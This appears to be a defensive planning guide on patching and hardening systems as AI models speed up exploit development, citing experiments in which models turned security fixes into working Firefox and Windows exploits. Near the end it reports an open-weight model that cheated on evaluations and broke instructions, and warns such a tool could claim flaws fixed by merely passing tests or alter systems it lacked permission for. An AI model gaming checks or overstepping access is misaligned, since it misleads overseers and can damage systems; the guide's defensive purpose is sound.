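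An attacker still has to pay for computing, find a way in, stay unnoticed and turn access into money or damage. A defender can make all but the first of these harder. Being small is no longer much protection, since a hacker who breaks into companies for about $50 each has little reason to skip small ones.

### Step 3: rank systems by exposure and by time to change

An organisation can't improve everything at once, so it needs to know which systems outsiders can reach and how long each would take to fix or replace. The time needed is often harder to work out. The NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* warns about "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations choose short-term gains over sturdy products. In November the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

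The table applies the formula from step 1 to an imaginary firm, with invented times and a four-month lag.

| System | Who can reach it | Time to change | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-login gateway | Anyone | One week | Nearly four months after the closed model's release |
| Customer website | Anyone | Three months | One month after |
| Old stock-control server | Staff only | Nine months | Five months before |
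| Encryption in products and archives | Varies, and the firm has no complete list | Two years | 20 months before |

The gateway comes first because it is exposed and the work is quick. The old server needs temporary protection until its replacement arrives, such as a separate part of the network that few machines can contact. Some systems can come off the internet, which is the first thing the NCSC asks of IT teams, according to KBY Technologies. Patching a service is much less urgent when nobody outside can reach it. In the Risky Business podcast *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, the agency's chief technology officer explains why organisations can't rely on patching faster alone and must also expose less and design their systems better.

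Replacing cryptography is slow because encryption is built into websites, payment terminals, backups, door locks and bought software, and many firms have never listed where they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms when they announced weaknesses on 5 December, so a firm can't yet tell from the announcement what to replace first. It can still list where it uses encryption, ask each supplier when it will support the newer standards, and avoid buying equipment whose encryption can't be changed later. Data that must stay secret for many years deserves priority, since someone could copy it now and decrypt it once a method exists. A firm that relies on dozens of suppliers will probably need longer to switch than Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves.

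### Step 4: set patching targets

Software makers often publish a fix before most users can install it. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to see roughly where the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it is called the **patch gap**.

The gap between a fix's release and its installation used to be less dangerous because few people could quickly turn what the fix revealed into an attack. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the 2017 WannaCry attack began 59 days after Microsoft released its fix. In a 2020 analysis, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

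Xiao and colleagues gave six Anthropic models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The median time between a fix becoming visible and its release was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, produced two with its safeguards off. The tests used only that component, not the whole browser, so each exploit would have been only one stage of a real attack.

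The second test used 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the patched flaws and produced eight exploits that gave full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them. Firms should probably not postpone patches because of such ratings. Even Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

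Mythos Preview was a restricted model, but a downloadable one can now do similar work. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for upcoming Firefox versions. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, without any provider's safeguards intervening. It did so within a 48-hour limit and for about $1,000 in computing per version.

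The $1,000 price leaves out more than $100,000 of preparation and earlier attempts, so a newcomer would be unlikely to succeed for that amount. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome after a further $100,000 or so of spending. The experiment is good evidence of a threat to Firefox users and a reason to expect similar attacks on software that is updated more slowly, but it doesn't show that every product is equally easy to attack.

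#### A worked example of exposure

Suppose a firm takes 14 days to install updates, and its supplier's gap equals the Firefox median:

`19 days to release + 14 days to install = 33 days of exposure`

If the firm cuts installation to 3 days, 22 days remain. It can't shorten the first 19 by working faster, because there is nothing to install yet.

An attacker also needs time to build the exploit, so the last two columns subtract 30 days (roughly the old pace) and 2 days (the time limit in the GLM-5.3 experiment), respectively.

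| Fix to release | Release to installation | Total exposure | Days at risk, exploit takes 30 days | Days at risk, exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days | 14 days | 33 days | 3 | 31 |
| 19 days | 3 days | 22 days | None | 20 |
| 7 days | 3 days | 10 days | None | 8 |

When exploits took longer to develop, a firm that installed updates promptly was usually safe. With faster exploits, it is at risk for most of the gap, and the largest further improvement has to come from the supplier. The last row assumes that the supplier releases fixes a week after they become visible. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, although a fix that needs more testing can miss the next one. Customers can ask suppliers how long their fixes stay visible before release, and consider the answer when they renew a contract.

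#### Deadlines

The most useful public model for deadlines is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to American civilian agencies issued on 10 June. It bases the urgency of each repair on four questions:

1. Can the public reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers already exploit?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

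CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an official identifier, so an organisation has to answer only the first. Together, the answers set a deadline of 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, according to a Taiwanese report by 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*. The 3-day deadline applies to an already exploited flaw on a publicly reachable system, if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. Before June, agencies mostly had 14 to 21 days to fix flaws on the list.

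Weekends count towards the three days. An agency that can't fix the flaw in time can instead disable the system or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). In some cases CISA (2026) also requires a check for intruders who got in before the patch, because patching the flaw doesn't remove them.

The order binds only federal agencies, but CISA's acting director "strongly encourages all partners" to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy. The order also affects some suppliers, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for American government use, made matching rules compulsory by 7 December. Private customers of the same cloud companies may benefit without having to request the changes.

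KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch within hours. That is realistic for exposed systems that update automatically, and three days is a sensible maximum for other urgent cases. Most organisations are far from meeting either target. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list last year and that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. A firm at that median would have to patch about 14 times faster to meet a three-day deadline, so it should measure its current patching times before committing to one.

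Heaton also cites the security company Checkmarx, which reports that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. Unless Checkmarx corrected for this, recent medians are too short because they leave out flaws that attackers will exploit later. A flaw disclosed in 2026, for example, may not be exploited until 2028. A decline is believable, but the experiments on Firefox and Windows are better evidence for it.

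#### Why triage matters

Suppose that 2,000 of the flaws recorded in a year affect a firm's software. If attackers exploit 1.4% of them, the share VulnCheck reports for all recorded flaws, then

`2,000 × 1.4% = 28 flaws need urgent action`

The firm can't know in advance which 28 of the 2,000 flaws attackers will use. If it treats all 2,000 as emergencies, it makes about 71 urgent repairs for each one that stops a real attack. Suppose it uses CISA's questions to narrow the list to 150, and 25 of the 28 are among them. Then one urgent repair in six stops a real attack. The firm leaves the other 1,850 flaws to ordinary updates, including the three dangerous ones that didn't make the list.

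A firm's own share may be well above 1.4% if it uses popular software that faces the internet. The share could also rise as exploits become easier to develop. If it doubled to 2.8%, the same firm would have 56 urgent cases, so the calculation is worth repeating every few months.

### Step 5: harden and detect

AISI's December ranges give a rough idea of what basic measures achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs on Doing Life, whose designers followed baseline security guidance, according to Faisal. It finished one in ten runs on the harder advanced version and none of 12 on Zero Energy.

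This pattern is consistent with basic measures helping, but the ranges differ in several ways at once, so the results can't show which measure helped most. There were also few runs, and a true success rate of up to about 22% could still plausibly produce no successes in 12.

The chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds follows the same formula as the earlier chance of at least one catastrophe among many holders of a model.

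| Success rate per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |

Hardening that cuts an attacker's chance of success from 30% to 10% per attempt gives good protection against one attempt but much less against ten. The organisation also has to notice early failed attempts and shut the attacker out before later ones. AISI's July ranges had no active defenders, so their results don't show how much detection adds. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from November, gives some encouragement because the tools used in the attacks it describes produced so much detectable activity. But an alert is little use if nobody responds until Monday, because an agent can work all weekend. The plan should name someone who can disconnect a machine outside working hours, or let software do it automatically.

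Layers of defence inside a system also help. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that some of the flaws found in the browser were useless alone, because an attacker would first need another flaw to take over the isolated process that displays web pages. GLM-5.3 combined flaws in the Firefox experiment, so layers don't guarantee safety, but they force an attacker to solve more problems and give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

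Some attacks will succeed anyway. Backups that an intruder can't reach or erase limit the damage, provided that staff have practised restoring from them.

### Step 6: use AI to find and fix flaws, with people to check

An organisation that writes its own software can search it for security bugs with the same kinds of model that attackers use. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Few organisations have engineers like Mozilla's, so for most of them the speed of this work depends on how many people are available to do it.

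Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox illustrates the checking involved. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory flaw after twenty minutes. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two others also confirmed it. The team then sent Mozilla a description and a proposed fix, which Claude had written and the team had checked. Most firms can't spare three people to check each finding, but at least one person who didn't run the search should reproduce it.

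Even when every report is careful, the volume can be a problem. Mozilla received 112 reports in two weeks, or eight a day. It fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, of which 22 were security flaws (Axios, *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). The rest, about four in five, were ordinary bugs that could have waited.

A team can avoid a pile of unread findings by limiting each search for software flaws to what it can check and repair. It should start with code that handles data from outsiders, and fix confirmed flaws before looking for more. A firm that only uses bought software should skip these searches and spend the money on installing updates faster.

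### Step 7: name the events that reopen the plan

A yearly review is too slow when a capability can spread from one company to the public in four months. A quarterly review of the whole plan would match the schedule on which CISA has agencies confirm their list of internet addresses and domain names, though some events should prompt a review sooner.

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A closed model passes an attack test that no model had passed | The dates from step 1 |
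| A developer announces that capable weights will be public soon | Which urgent repairs can be finished first. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave two weeks' notice |
| CISA lists a flaw in the organisation's software as exploited | That software, the same day |
| A standards agency names a weak encryption algorithm | The order in which to replace cryptography |
| A supplier ends support or releases updates more slowly | Whether to isolate or replace the product |
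| The organisation loses access to an AI tool it relies on | The fallback, which staff should already have tested |
| Unfixed flaws grow for a month | How much to scan, and how many people make repairs |

Each event needs an owner who watches for it and has the authority to call the meeting. Otherwise the list will have little effect.

### A small firm, a hospital and a software maintainer

The same seven steps need different amounts of work in different places.

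A **small firm** mostly runs software that others wrote, and may have nobody working on security full time. The first principle in the NCSC's guidance on vulnerabilities, reissued on 1 May, is to "update by default", according to SQ Magazine. Automatic updates occasionally break something, but for a small firm this is nearly always less risky than patching by hand weeks later. Where automation isn't possible, the agency recommends ranking fixes by risk, according to CyberMaterial. In an afternoon, the firm can list what it exposes to the internet. It can then close what it doesn't need and require strong logins for the rest. It can leave most of step 6 to its suppliers, but should ask how quickly they patch.

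A **hospital** can't meet a three-day deadline for many of its machines. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, or firmware that only the manufacturer can change. CISA's alternative, taking a system offline, could harm patients if it runs a scanner or delivers drugs. The hospital therefore has to rank systems by clinical importance as well as exposure, keep old devices on separate networks, let them connect only to the machines they need, and practise working without them. It should also write update times into its next purchase contracts, since a scanner may stay in use for many years.

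Steelwise's *The NCSC says brace for a patch wave* reports that NHS England, part of Britain's health service, ordered nearly all its public code repositories made private by 11 May because AI could find flaws in them. It objects that hiding code doesn't repair it. The objection is mostly right. Anyone could have copied the code earlier, and the Windows experiment suggests that a capable model can work without source code. Hiding the repositories has some value because it conceals later fixes until their release, but it leaves a hospital's old and exposed machines just as vulnerable as before.

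A **software maintainer** controls the first part of the patch gap. In the worked example, cutting the time from visible fix to release from 19 days to 7 would reduce every user's exposure by 12 days, even for those who install updates slowly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release sooner, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. A project that develops entirely in public may find it hard to keep fixes private, but it can at least prepare the release before it publishes the fix.

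In the longer run, Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws in software, for example by rewriting critical parts in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This takes years and won't remove every kind of flaw, but it is the most lasting of these remedies because it doesn't depend on patching each flaw before attackers exploit it.

Maintainers also have to protect their own time. Mozilla's developers found reports easier to trust when they came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed fix, according to SC Media. A project can require these before reading an AI-assisted report.

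### How plans fail

Some organisations react to a design reconstruction as if it were a working model. OpenMythos gave attackers no trained weights, so a firm that cancelled leave or bought emergency software because of it would have wasted money and made staff less likely to believe the next alarm. An organisation can avoid this mistake by checking whether anyone can download trained weights. If staff keep reopening the plan because of headlines when none of the listed events has occurred, the organisation is already making it.

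Waiting for proof of attacks is the opposite error. CISA listed the php2shell flaws as exploited just five days after it had reported seeing no attacks. A firm that started work then and followed CISA's deadline had three days to find every affected website, fix it and look for intruders. A firm that had acted on the original disclosure had probably finished by then. Proof that attackers used an open-weight model may never come. A manager who refuses to fund patching until there has been an incident is in effect waiting for the firm itself to be attacked.

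Other plans produce reports faster than anyone can make repairs, as happened to many open-source projects that received Glasswing findings. Suppose a firm's scanner finds 40 real flaws a week and its team fixes 15. After a 13-week quarter, the firm has 325 unfixed flaws and a written list of them that an attacker could steal. The burden is worse when the reports go to someone else. SC Media reports that curl ended its payments for reported flaws in January because of low-quality AI reports. The number of exposed flaws still open after their deadline is therefore a better measure of success than the number found. If it rises for several weeks, the team should scan less and repair more.

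The last common failure is adopting an open model without checking it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, broke its instructions. A defensive tool that behaves this way could report a flaw as fixed when it has only made the test pass, or change systems it had no permission to touch. Before adopting a model, a firm should test it on code whose flaws the firm already knows, including some code that has been repaired, and confirm every result with a separate program. The model should start without passwords, internet access or a connection to live systems, and staff should read its logs before giving it more access.

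These checks take time, so it makes sense to do them before an emergency. Hugging Face had to find a second model during July's attack because its first choice was unavailable. The Stack attributes the unavailability to government restrictions, and other accounts attribute it to the model's safeguards. An organisation with fewer engineers than Hugging Face should choose its fallback now, store a copy or arrange a host for it, and have staff practise with it at least once.
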